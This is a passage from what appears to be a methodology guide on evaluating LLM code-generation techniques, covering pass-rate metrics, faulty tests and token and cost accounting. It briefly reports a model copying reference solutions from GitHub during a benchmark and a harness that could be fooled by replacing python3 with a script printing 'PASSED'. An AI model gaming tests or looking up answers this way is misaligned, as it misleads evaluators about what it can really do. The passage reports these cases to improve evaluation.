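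**Programs with different mistakes can get the same score.** On the second-largest-value problem, the self-repair program scored 0.5 because it crashes on lists with a single distinct value. It needs only one more check. The program `min(numbers)`, which prints the smallest value, is simply wrong but also scores 0.5, because the smallest value happens to be the second-largest in the two tests where the lists have more than one distinct value. The direct-prompting program scores lower, at 0.25, although its only mistake is not removing duplicates.

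Human graders can make this distinction. Hao and colleagues had people rate correctness from 1 to 4 on a separate set of 161 tasks. A 3 meant that the main function works but some details are missing, and a 2 meant that the code has only the core function. Yang and colleagues warn that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw in the program, and they consider the share of tests passed meaningful only for comparing models.

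### When the two measures disagree

AvgPassRatio can rank techniques differently from Pass@1 because it gives failed programs credit for the tests they pass. Hao and colleagues compared their company's model, aiXcoder XL, with GitHub Copilot on 175 tasks.

| | aiXcoder XL | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 86 | 81 |
| Pass@1 | 49.14% | 46.29% |
| AvgPassRatio | 68.68% | 69.55% |
| Average pass ratio on unsolved tasks | 38.4% | 43.3% |

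The last row follows from the identity above. Copilot solved five fewer tasks, but its failed programs passed just enough additional tests to put it ahead on AvgPassRatio. Both gaps are small, and Hao and colleagues concluded that the two performed similarly. The APPS results contain a similar reversal on the 3,000 interview problems. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-Neo on strict accuracy, 0.70% to 0.57% (a difference of about four problems), but lower on the test case average, 9.11% to 9.85%.

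Tian and Chen's experiments with GPT-4o-mini on CodeContests-Raw, the original CodeContests test set, provide a clearer example. One of the agent-based techniques they tested, TGen, uses the results of running the public tests.

| | Direct prompting | TGen |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 165 | 14 | 15 |
| Pass@1 | 8.48% | 9.09% |
| AvgPassRatio | 18.16% | 13.17% |
| Average pass ratio on unsolved problems | 10.6% | 4.5% |

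TGen leads on Pass@1 by a single problem, which could easily be chance. It trails by five points on AvgPassRatio, which is equivalent to full credit for eight problems, and the whole deficit comes from programs that failed. The split is wider on the extended version of the benchmark, which has about 190 more tests. TGen solved 13 problems there and direct prompting solved 8, but TGen's AvgPassRatio was 12.82% and direct prompting's was 17.96%. The same pattern appears with Qwen2.5-Coder on both versions, but with DeepSeek-Coder and Gemini 1.5 Flash, TGen was ahead on both measures.

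Tian and Chen do not explain the split. It may arise because a repair loop that never succeeds can end with a worse program than it started with, perhaps one that crashes on every input, while a simple first attempt would still have passed a few easy tests. To find out, an evaluator could sort the unsolved problems by whether their programs pass no tests, some or nearly all, and record why the programs in the first group fail. If most of them crash, the technique could submit the draft that did best on the public tests instead of the last one.

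Whether Pass@1 or AvgPassRatio should decide a comparison depends on how the programs will be used. If people will run them as they are, a program that passes 13% of its tests is as useless as one that passes none, and a higher AvgPassRatio doesn't compensate for a lower Pass@1. If a developer will finish the programs, the failed ones matter too, although the share of tests passed is only a rough guide to the work remaining. The main measure is best chosen before the experiment, because researchers could otherwise pick whichever result favours their technique when the two measures disagree.

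Adding tests can also lower Pass@1 while raising AvgPassRatio. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval, with hundreds more tests for each. For the smallest model that Yin and colleagues studied, Pass@1 fell from 68.90% on HumanEval to 62.20% on HumanEval+, while AvgPassRatio rose from 79.66% to 81.01%.

### Long tasks that almost nothing solves

The original reason for partial credit applies again to benchmarks that ask for whole programs or hours of work. In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested on ProgramBench fully solved any of the 200 tasks. They therefore added a measure called "% Almost", the share of tasks on which a model passes at least 95% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 3.0%, and six of the nine scored zero.

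Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each of 46 tasks into subtasks instead of counting individual tests. A task might be to reproduce an experiment or repair a data pipeline. Each subtask gets a score r between 0 and 1, and the reward R for the task is their weighted average:

```
R = (w_1 × r_1 + ... + w_K × r_K) / (w_1 + ... + w_K)
```

The weights are equal by default, but the benchmark's designers put more weight on the final goal where they think it necessary. The visible checks carry little weight, and the hidden, harder cases carry most of it. The designers choose these weights deliberately, unlike the number of tests per problem, but other designers might choose differently.

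Ten of the 17 models completed no task perfectly, so Pass@1 could not separate them, but mean reward could. Among models that reached 0.95 on exactly one task, mean reward ranged from 0.27 for GPT-5.4 to 0.32 for GLM 5.2. Of the 782 runs, 50 reached 0.95 and another 90 fell between 0.75 and 0.95. Kimi K2.6 had no run above 0.95 but five in that range, so it made some progress. The rankings by pass rate and mean reward agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

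The paper also uses "pass@1" for the share of tasks with a reward of at least 0.95. Grok 4.5 scored 28.3% by that definition but completed only 19.6% of the tasks perfectly. Only the 19.6% matches Pass@1 as other papers define it, so a measure with a threshold below 1 should state the threshold in its name.

Other schemes limit the credit a partly correct solution can get. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild circuits that they can test but not inspect. The main score is the share of tests passed, weighted by the number of clock cycles in each, and it averaged 28.3% when agents had no description of the circuit's function. A design gets credit for low power use, speed and small area only if it passes every test.

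A final score also doesn't show when the progress happened. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) describes repeated checkpoints during a run, which show whether an agent is still advancing, has stalled or has undone earlier work. Two agents may both finish at 0.5, one after steady progress and the other after breaking something that worked.

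## Choosing problems and tests

### Problems that separate techniques

A problem helps to compare techniques only if some of them solve it and others don't. Xu and colleagues tested their technique BeSpec and nine others on 877 problems with three models, giving 2,631 problem-model pairs. All ten techniques solved 626 of the pairs, and none solved another 854. Every difference between the techniques came from the remaining 1,151 pairs (44%).

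On an easy benchmark, every technique solves nearly all the problems. Tian and Chen left out HumanEval and MBPP because models already exceed 95% Pass@1 on them with direct prompting. At 95%, HumanEval has about eight unsolved problems. A technique that solved all eight would gain only five points, and some of them may be unsolved because their tests are wrong. Recent papers therefore tend to use contest problems.

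Very hard problems leave little room for a technique to lower the score, because models already fail most of them. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 232 problems from China's National Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Writing in Python, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 83.3% of the easy problems, 51.3% of the medium ones and 5.8% of the hard ones. The medium problems leave the most room for a technique to do better or worse.

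Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the benchmark that OpenAI had judged about 30% broken, and Claude Opus 5 then resolved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that were kept. The paper also introduced a Hard split, on which eleven systems scored between 52.9% and 98.0%. That split has only 51 tasks, so each one changes a system's score by about two percentage points.

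An evaluator can choose a benchmark by first running a pilot of direct prompting on the model to be used. If the model solves between a fifth and four-fifths of the problems, scores have room to rise or fall. If the evaluator also uses the pilot to drop individual problems, direct prompting needs newly generated programs for the real comparison. Reusing the pilot programs would make direct prompting look worse than it is, because some problems were kept only because the pilot program happened to fail on them.

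### Memorized problems

A model may have seen a benchmark's problems and solutions during training, in which case its score partly measures recall. This can understate a technique's benefit, because direct prompting may recall the answer and leave nothing to improve. It can also overstate the benefit, because a technique that drafts twenty programs may get twenty chances to recall the answer.

Dated collections reduce the risk of memorization by using problems published after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench records a release date for every problem, and Xu and colleagues used the 112 released since the start of 2025. With gpt-5-mini, direct prompting solved 42.9% of them, compared with 72.3% of the APPS sample. That gap doesn't measure memorization, because the two sets also differ in difficulty. All three of their models came out after January 2025, so the training data could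 still include some of the problems. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter selection of 41 problems from rounds held on the contest site Codeforces between March 1 and June 9, 2026, a window meant to fall after its model's stated cutoff.

Choosing problems by date does not stop an agent from looking up the answers while it works. Dan and colleagues disabled network access after a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on tasks it appeared to solve. Of its 351 apparent solutions, only 237 held up once they blocked GitHub.

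Evaluators who use fresh problems usually have to write their own tests, because contest sites such as Codeforces don't publish theirs. These tests may accept wrong programs or reject correct ones.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* reports a hand check of GPT-Neo programs that passed their tests. Eight of 12 were wrong on problems with two tests, and one of six was wrong on problems with three. The paper reports false positive rates below 1% because it divides the eight wrong programs by the 886 two-test problems that the model had not really solved. For Pass@1, the more relevant denominator is 12, because the model appeared to solve 12 two-test problems but had solved only four.

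HumanEval, with fewer than eight tests per problem, had the same weakness. In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced EvalPlus, a framework that generates additional tests, and used it to build HumanEval+. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that HumanEval+ adds about 764 tests per problem. Some come from mutation, which makes small changes to existing inputs, and others from differential testing, which looks for inputs on which programs disagree. The survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) reports that the new tests lowered pass@k by up to 15% across 14 models of the time.

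The OJBench study found the same pattern on harder problems. Its tests come from the contest organizers and average about 32 per problem. Every model's score fell as Wang, Liu and colleagues used more of those tests.

Even expert-written suites miss some bugs. Xie and colleagues audited 20,375 human submissions that the Japanese contest site AtCoder had accepted. They gave a coding agent each problem's statement and one correct solution, and the agent wrote up to 50 difficult inputs without seeing the official tests or the submissions. Its inputs exposed 589 submissions (2.9%) as wrong. Four other agents raised the total to 906 (4.4%). The official tests were still better overall, catching 93.6% of the logic bugs in submissions that AtCoder had rejected, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests.

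### Tests that reject right programs

Researchers often strengthen a benchmark by generating tests automatically, but many of these tests are faulty. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes creating additional CodeContests tests by randomly changing existing inputs, for instance by raising or lowering a number, and keeping a new input if 30 correct solutions gave the same output for it. It estimates that the new tests, together with filtering out poorly covered problems, cut the false positive rate from 62% to 4%.

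However, an input can be illegal even when 30 programs agree on the output. Suppose a problem's input must be a positive number and a mutated test uses zero. Thirty programs may print the same meaningless answer, while another correct program crashes. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how common illegal inputs are by writing a validator for each problem, a program that checks an input against the limits in the statement. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests passed. The same team ran real contest submissions on 10,166 of the problems and found that, for more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions.

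The other main cause is that many problems have several correct answers. A topological sort, for example, orders tasks so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and often many orders are valid. A scorer that compares the output with one stored answer rejects every other correct answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes both faults in the CodeContests test set, which Tian and Chen also used, as did Xu and colleagues. Of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

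The stored answers can also be wrong, because they usually come from running a reference program. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that, of 135 benchmark reference programs that at least one reviewer had rejected, 77 were defective, 22 of them only at a numeric limit.

In repository benchmarks, tests often require something that the instructions never mention. Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 141 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks for this reason. The instructions for one task were to fall back on a directory name, and two agents correctly returned `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample` because the original programmer had removed the suffix. Strengthening the tests can add more such cases. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a project that generated new tests for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On 53 of those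 tasks, some of the new tests were tied to details of the reference patch.

### The same programs on APPS and APPS-Eval

Xu and colleagues generated one set of programs and scored it on both APPS and APPS-Eval, which has over 100 more tests per problem. The table shows results for direct prompting and for BeSpec, which predicts how a correct program should behave and rewrites the problem statement when its drafts show a misunderstanding.

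| Model and technique | Pass@1, APPS | Pass@1, APPS-Eval | AvgPassRatio, APPS | AvgPassRatio, APPS-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-coder-30b, direct prompting | 35.0% | 13.7% | 39.7% | 34.4% |
| qwen3-coder-30b, BeSpec | 68.0% | 28.0% | 80.2% | 68.2% |
| gpt-5-mini, direct prompting | 72.3% | 29.3% | 78.0% | 64.0% |
| gpt-5-mini, BeSpec | 88.0% | 37.3% | 93.1% | 75.5% |

With qwen3-coder-30b, BeSpec's Pass@1 fell by 40 points and its AvgPassRatio by only 12. Pass@1 is more sensitive because every added test is another chance for a program that had solved the problem to fail. If a program is right on 99% of inputs and the evaluator adds 100 random tests, it still passes about 99% of them, but its chance of passing all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Similarly, if one of 100 tests has a wrong expected output, a correct program's pass ratio drops by only 0.01, but Pass@1 counts the whole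 problem as failed.

The new tests also changed how the techniques compared. With gpt-5-mini, the ten techniques scored 72.3% to 88.0% on APPS but 29.3% to 37.3% on APPS-Eval, so the gap between best and worst roughly halved. PairCoder, which pairs a planning agent with a coding agent, solved nine more problems on APPS than SpecFix, which rewrites ambiguous problem statements, but two fewer on APPS-Eval.

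Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the extended tests exposing failures the original ones missed. Weak original tests must explain some of it, given what the APPS researchers found by hand, but several things suggest that faulty tests explain much of the rest.

Nearly the same share of each model's solved problems survived the new tests. Across the 30 combinations of technique and model in the BeSpec experiments, Pass@1 on APPS-Eval was 37% to 44% of Pass@1 on APPS. In Tian and Chen's results for four older models, it was 38% to 47%. The models in these results solved from 18% to 88% of the APPS sample. A constant share would result if the tests for a fixed set of problems rejected nearly every program. If the new tests mainly caught bugs, the strongest model would probably have kept a clearly larger share of its solutions.

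With qwen3-coder-30b, BeSpec solved 204 problems on APPS but only 84 on APPS-Eval, so 120 programs went from solved to unsolved. If the programs that had already failed on APPS kept their average pass ratio, those 120 passed only about 70% of the tests on APPS-Eval. A program that fails 30% of typical tests would have about a 1% chance of passing 13 independent ones, the average number of original tests per problem in APPS-Eval's training data. The added tests must therefore contain inputs of a different kind. These could be illegal inputs or legitimate edge cases that the original tests lacked.

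The second explanation is possible because of how the tests were made. In *CodeScore*, Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023) built APPS-Eval by inferring the input type from the existing tests, enumerating more inputs that fit the type and the task, and running a correct program to get the expected outputs. They describe no separate validator, and their pass ratio requires the output to equal the stored one, so a different valid answer counts as a failure.

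Added tests usually cause a smaller drop when researchers have checked them. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote tests aimed at particular wrong submissions and validated every input. With these tests, GPT-5-mini's Pass@1 fell from 78.4% to 76.7%, and the largest drop among five model settings was 3.5 points. Their starting tests were better than those in APPS, so this comparison is only suggestive.

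*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives an idea of how large the faulty share can be. It reports audits of 2,821 programs that had passed the tests used to reward a model in training but then failed an extended suite. The first audit classed 69% of them as truly wrong, but the figure fell to 60% and then 48% as the criteria improved. The other failures came from faulty tests, illegal inputs, differences in convention and resource limits. The paper also warns that a test isn't necessarily broken when every program fails it, because they may all have made the same wrong assumption. This warning applies to the constant share on APPS-Eval.

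These audits cover other test suites, so the number of faulty problems in APPS-Eval is uncertain. If every program that passed APPS were correct, and the solved problems were typical, the added tests would have to be faulty on nearly 60% of the problems to explain BeSpec's drop from 68.0% on APPS to 28.0% on APPS-Eval. The true figure is probably lower, but neither score is a reliable measure of BeSpec's real success rate.

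### Checking a test suite

An evaluator can treat a test suite as a classifier that sorts programs into right and wrong, and measure its errors on programs whose status is already known. *AetherCode* (2025), a set of contest problems, uses two rates:

```
true positive rate = right programs that pass / all right programs
true negative rate = wrong programs that fail / all wrong programs
```

Both rates are necessary because a suite that rejects every solution has a perfect true negative rate, and a suite with no tests has a perfect true positive rate.

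The first step is to check that the test inputs are valid. Xie and colleagues had a model write each validator from the problem statement alone, so that the model could not fit it to the inputs it would later check. Each validator then had to accept every official input and reject an empty one. If a problem has no official tests, the examples in its statement can be used to check the validator instead.

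Next, the evaluator runs known correct programs, preferably several by different people, and leaves out the program that produced the expected outputs, since it passes by construction. This should be easy for APPS-Eval, because its training problems come with an average of 13 reference programs each. If many of the other programs for a problem fail the added tests, the tests are probably at fault. A single failure is also worth checking, because at least 4.4% of the audited AtCoder submissions labelled as correct were wrong. The expected outputs can be wrong too. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 of their initial findings, 123 of them from one problem, when a vote among other accepted submissions went against their reference answers.

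Checking tests against a known correct program matters even more when a model wrote the tests. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that model-written suites rejected 58% to 92% of correct solutions to HumanEval+ problems. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct program cut that to 5% or less. The remaining suites still rejected 83% to 100% of wrong solutions, though fewer problems had a usable suite.

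Problems with several valid answers need a checker, a program that decides whether an output satisfies the problem instead of comparing it with a stored answer. Shi and colleagues test each checker with a plausible wrong answer and a correct answer that differs from the reference. If a checker is too hard to write, dropping the problem is safer, as OJBench did.

Running known wrong programs against the tests shows whether the tests are strong enough. Rejected contest submissions work well because they contain mistakes people actually made. On 1,000 problems that need no special checker, Shi and colleagues found that the valid CodeContests tests rejected only 76% of known wrong programs. Trivial submissions are also worth trying. Dan and colleagues confirmed that an empty patch fails every task in their benchmark. They also found that the original SWE-Bench Pro harness could pass an agent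 that changed no source code but replaced the `python3` command with a script that printed "PASSED". They now apply each patch to a clean copy of the task before running the tests.

*CodeContests+* keeps a high-quality subset of problems on which both rates are at least 0.9. An evaluator who applies a similar threshold should do so before running any technique and report how many problems it removed.

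## Measuring token and time overhead

Pass@1 and AvgPassRatio can be computed from only the final program and its test results, but measuring token and time overhead requires a log of everything the technique did to produce that program. Papers differ in what they log and how they add it up.

### Which tokens to count

Token overhead should cover every model call on every problem that a technique attempts, but some of the tokens are easy to leave out:

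- Fixed text at the start of every prompt, such as role instructions and descriptions of tools. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) measured this text at about 16,000 to 20,000 tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.
- Hidden reasoning.
- Tests, plans and reviews that the model writes for its own use. Specine's tester writes tests for every problem, including those that the first draft solves.
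- Discarded drafts, and calls that the harness repeats after an unreadable reply.
- All the calls on problems that the technique fails to solve. These problems tend to cost more than the solved ones, because a repair loop keeps going until it reaches its limit.

Reasoning tokens need particular care because systems log them differently. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents 312 times on one machine-learning task. The agents generated 25.1 million tokens, including 8.7 million reasoning tokens. They logged reasoning separately from output, so counting only the output column would have missed about a third of the generated tokens. OpenAI's completion count already includes reasoning tokens, so adding them again would count them twice.

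Logs can also contain the same call several times. Claude Code's request log repeats each message whenever it saves the conversation again, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka matched entries by message ID before adding them up. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Regenerate, Debug*, did the same kind of matching, kept failed problems in the total, and separately recorded runs that an outage had interrupted. These rules are reasonable as long as every technique in the comparison follows them.

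Overhead depends on the model as well as the technique, because many techniques stop as soon as a program passes the public tests, and stronger models tend to pass sooner. In Tian and Chen's experiments, self-repair with DeepSeek-Coder used 2.06 million tokens, 3.2 times the 0.64 million used by direct prompting. On the same problems with the stronger Gemini 1.5 Flash, self-repair used 0.99 million tokens, about twice the 0.50 million used by direct prompting.

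### Why prompts dominate long runs

Because the harness resends the context with every call, the input grows quickly in a long run. Suppose the first prompt has P tokens and every step adds a tokens to the conversation, some from the model's reply and some from the output of a tool, such as a test run. Over n steps, the total input is:

```
input tokens = n × P + a × n × (n − 1) / 2
```

The last term grows with the square of the number of steps. The table uses a first prompt of 5,000 tokens, replies of 500 tokens and tool outputs of 1,000 tokens, so a is 1,500.

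| Steps | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 117,500 | 5,000 | 24 |
| 50 | 2,087,500 | 25,000 | 84 |
| 100 | 7,925,000 | 50,000 | 159 |

Going from 50 steps to 100 doubles the output tokens but multiplies the input tokens by 3.8. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of input to output is realistic. The 312 runs by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used 1.86 billion input tokens and 25.1 million output tokens, a ratio of about 74 to 1.

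The number of steps can affect token use more than the length of the instructions does. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared harnesses on the same tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lightest harness, mini-SWE-agent, used the most tokens because it took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and its history grew with each step.

Counting only completion tokens therefore understates an agent's token use. In the 50-step example, it would miss 99% of the tokens.

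### Prompt caching and the price of a run

Most of the input in a long run is text the provider has already processed. Prompt caching stores the results of that processing, so a later request can reuse them at a lower price if it begins with the same text. If a harness shortens or rewrites an early message, the provider has to reprocess everything from that point on.

An invoice can therefore contain four kinds of tokens, and the cost of a run is:

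```
cost = ordinary input × input price
     + cache writes   × write price
     + cache reads    × read price
     + output         × output price
```

Cache writes are new input that the provider stores for reuse, and cache reads are input that it finds in the cache. *Harness or Model?* (2026) calculates ordinary input by subtracting both from the total. Without this step, cached tokens would be counted twice for systems whose reported input total already includes them.

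*DeltaSelect* (2026) lists the prices of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as of August 16, 2026. These prices can be applied to the 50-step run above. Each request after the first repeats the whole previous request and adds 1,500 tokens. If the cache works perfectly, only the first prompt and these additions are uncached.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 78,500 | $0.25 | $0.020 |
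| Cache reads | 2,009,000 | $0.02 | $0.040 |
| Output | 25,000 | $1.20 | $0.030 |
| Total with caching | 2,112,500 | | $0.090 |
| Total without caching | 2,112,500 | $0.20 for input | $0.448 |

The two runs use the same number of tokens, but the run without caching costs five times as much. Over 300 problems, it would cost about $134, compared with about $27 with caching.

Providers also discount cached tokens by different amounts. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that a cached token costs 0.287 of the full input price at GLM-5.3-Flash's vendor and 0.033 at DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. In the example, the ratio is 0.1 and cache reads make up 45% of the cost. They would make up 21% at a ratio of 0.033 and 70% at 0.287. A technique that sends a long history therefore costs much more at one vendor than at the other. This doesn't always change a ranking, since the three harnesses in that paper kept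 their order when each model's tokens were priced at the other vendor's rates.

### Different counts of the same runs

The token table in Sun and colleagues' paper shows how much measured overhead depends on its definition. They studied 27 kernels (low-level programs for Huawei's AI chips) that compiled and ran but produced wrong numbers. They compared running a repair agent once on each kernel with generating each kernel from scratch three times.

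| Tokens, in millions | Repair | Three regenerations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 0.23 | 6.44 | 27.64 |
| Output | 6.44 | 28.79 | 4.47 |
| Cache writes | 12.21 | 318.05 | 26.04 |
| Cache reads | 493.01 | 4,019.26 | 8.15 |
| "Uncached" (ordinary input and output) | 6.68 | 35.23 | 5.28 |
| All tokens | 511.90 | 4,372.53 | 8.54 |

Regeneration uses 8.54 times as many total tokens as repair and 5.28 times as many uncached tokens. The uncached count excludes cache writes, which the model still has to process in full. With cache writes included, repair uses 18.9 million tokens and regeneration uses 353.3 million, a ratio of 18.7.

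The rows can be combined by converting them to dollars. At the gpt-5.6-luna prices, repair would cost about $21 and regeneration about $196, a ratio of 9.5. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiments used a different model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. Sun and colleagues make no cost claims based on dollars, because the prices in their logs reflect subscription credits, not actual bills.

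All of these ratios compare one repair with three regenerations. A single regeneration used 2.85 times as many tokens as a repair and 1.76 times as many uncached tokens.

The totals also leave out the tokens used to generate the faulty kernels. That is fair for deciding what to do with a kernel that has already failed, but a comparison of complete pipelines has to include the first draft. If the first draft used as many tokens as an average regeneration, about 54 million per kernel, the pipeline with repair would use 73 million and the one with three regenerations 216 million. The ratio would drop from 8.54 to about 3.

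Counting only uncached tokens instead of all tokens can reverse a ranking. Sun and colleagues also compared their repair agent with Huawei's repair workflow, using the same model and faulty kernels. Huawei's workflow used 17.7% fewer uncached tokens per kernel, but almost twice as many tokens overall (37.5 million against 19.0 million).

Eishan Lawrence found similar reversals in *The Harness Tax*, a 2026 technical report that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka summarize. Lawrence kept the model fixed and sent the requests of twelve harness configurations through one gateway, a service that forwards requests to model providers. Several of the cost rankings reversed once the calculation included caching. A harness that sends more tokens can be cheaper if most of them are read from the cache. Most harnesses read 56% to 85% of their input from the cache, but Claude Code read almost none, which Lawrence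 traced to the way the gateway translated Claude Code's requests.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka saw the same kind of failure on another gateway. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Code read only 2% to 11% of its input from the cache, and a run cost $1.86 at list prices. A run with pi, a lighter harness that read about 98% from the cache, cost $0.08. With pi's cache share, a Claude Code run would have cost about $0.20. Claude Code read 96% to 97% of its input from the cache with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the harness alone doesn't explain the problem. They did not find the cause.

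An evaluator therefore has to measure the cached share of input for each combination of harness, model and provider. Intermediate software, such as a gateway, may misreport this share. The gateway in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* preserved the input and output totals but dropped the reasoning details and recalculated the cache fields. The harness reported 3.5 times the true cost because it applied its own price table to other companies' models.

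It is best to publish the four token counts next to any dollar figure, with the price list and its date, so that readers can reprice the runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this with their 312 runs, which cost $244 at the list prices of the two models they used. The same tokens would cost $9,939 at Claude Opus 5's prices, or $2,397 if 90% of the input came from the cache. These are not predictions of what Opus 5 would cost on the task, since another model would take a different number of steps.

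### What agents spend on repository tasks

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this overhead. It reports 16,000 runs of OpenHands, an open-source agent harness, in which eight models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, each attempted the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified four times. The harness sent the full conversation at every step, as in the calculation above.

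An agent run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and about 3,500 times as many as a code-reasoning question that the model answers in one reply. The abstract gives 1,000 for both. Most of the extra tokens were input tokens. The ratios compare different kinds of work, so they do not show how many more tokens an agent would use than direct prompting on the same problem.

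For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study found that cache reads made up most of the tokens and, despite their low price, the largest part of the cost in every phase of the work, from setup to the final summary. *Harness or Model?* found a similar split for one of its configurations, with 58% of the cost from cache reads, 17% from cache writes and 25% from output. In the single run that Bai and colleagues traced step by step, the cost of rereading the conversation rose slowly, and the expensive steps were those that added new material, such as opening a file or running tests.

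The cost formulas have two oddities. For Claude models, the formula subtracts cache reads from the input total but not cache writes, then charges for the writes separately. If the total includes the writes, the formula charges for them twice. The reported counts of ordinary input and cache writes are nearly equal throughout, as double counting would produce. Correcting this would make cache reads an even larger share of the cost, so the main finding would stand. For GPT-5, the formula charges cached tokens at 20% of the input price, although the price list beside it gives 10%.

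**More tokens did not mean more solved problems.** For each model and problem, Bai and colleagues sorted the four runs from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. When they sorted by output tokens instead, accuracy fell in the runs with the most output tokens. The expensive runs also repeated views and edits of the same files much more often.

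This doesn't show that a larger budget makes an agent worse. The differences in cost came from how the runs went, and failure may raise the cost, since an agent that has misunderstood a problem is likely to keep searching. Measuring the effect of a budget would take an experiment that sets different limits in advance and compares the results.

Token use also varied between models. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 on average. The models ranked in roughly the same order on the 230 problems that all of them solved and the 100 that none solved, so the gap did not come from some models attempting harder problems. All of them used more tokens on the unsolved problems, but the increase was less than 0.5 million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Leaving out failed problems would therefore lower average token use much more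 for some models than for others.

To plan a budget, a pilot on a random sample of problems is more dependable than judging the problems' difficulty or asking the agent to predict its token use. In SWE-bench Verified, experts' estimates of how long each fix would take a developer had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the tokens used. When Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the problem and predict its own token use, the correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all the models predicted too few tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task itself. The pilot should include several runs per problem, because the highest token count among the four runs was about twice the lowest on average and up to 30 times the lowest.

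### Units in published tables

Token figures from different papers often can't be compared directly. *AgentCoder* is a clear example. Its pipeline has a programmer that writes the code, a test designer that writes tests without seeing the code, and a script that runs the tests and returns the errors. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AgentCoder*, compared its overhead with that of other multi-agent pipelines using GPT-4:

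| Pipeline | Tokens, HumanEval / MBPP | "Overhead", HumanEval / MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCoder | 56.9K / 66.3K | 228.7 / 365.9 |
| Self-collaboration | 74.3K / 89.2K | 249.2 / 395.6 |
| MetaGPT | 138.2K / 206.5K | 1,248.5 / 1,583.6 |
| AgentVerse | 149.2K / 193.6K | 1,573.2 / 1,875.5 |
| ChatDev | 183.7K / 259.3K | 1,925.7 / 2,493.4 |

According to the caption, the token column covers only the agents' responses. It excludes prompts, which make up the larger share of tokens in a pipeline where each role reads what the others have written. The abstract calls the same figures the "overall token overhead" without this qualification. The last column gives execution time without a unit.

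It is also unclear whether the figures are per problem. If 56.9K is the total for HumanEval's 164 problems, AgentCoder used only about 350 response tokens per problem, but the sample program and tests in the appendix for one HumanEval problem are together clearly longer than that. If 56.9K is the figure for one problem, the pipeline wrote as much text as a short book for each small Python function, within five rounds. Neither reading fits well, so the table is useful at most for comparing the pipelines with one another.

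Even that comparison may not hold in other settings. AgentCoder used 23% fewer tokens than self-collaboration in this table. Tian and Chen, who also counted prompts, found almost no difference with GPT-4o-mini (16.84 million against 17.00 million tokens), and found that AgentCoder used 7% more with Qwen2.5-Coder. Their problems were also harder, so counting prompts may not fully explain why the results differ.

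Tian and Chen report only total time, in hours, and total tokens, in millions. Specine used 15.16 million tokens with DeepSeek-Coder, which is about 20,000 per problem if divided by the 765 distinct problems and about 12,000 if divided by all 1,230. Xu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting tokens per problem, in thousands.

To convert a token total to an average per problem, a reader needs the number of problems, the number of runs per problem and the kinds of tokens counted. Token counts are also hard to compare between models because each model family splits text into tokens differently. The same program can have different token counts with two models, so a small difference in counts may not reflect a real difference in usage.

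### Where the time goes

Time overhead has three parts:

- Model latency is the time from when a provider starts on a request to the last token of the reply. It depends mainly on the number of generated tokens, because a model produces them one after another but can process a prompt in large blocks.
- Execution is the time the harness spends running tests, compiling code or installing software.
- Queueing is the time a request waits for its turn, either because the provider limits the number of requests or because a local graphics card is busy.

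Latency and execution time depend mostly on the technique and the model. Queueing time depends on the evaluator's setup and the provider's load, so it is best to log it separately.

A technique can use fewer tokens than another and still take longer. Tian and Chen found that, with Qwen2.5-Coder, AgentCoder took 139.57 hours and used 16.90 million tokens, while MetaGPT took 110.45 hours and used 25.54 million. AgentCoder took 26% longer but used about a third fewer tokens. Tian and Chen don't break down the hours, so the reason is unclear. MetaGPT's extra tokens may mostly be prompt tokens, which are quick to process. AgentCoder also runs model-written tests, which can be slow.

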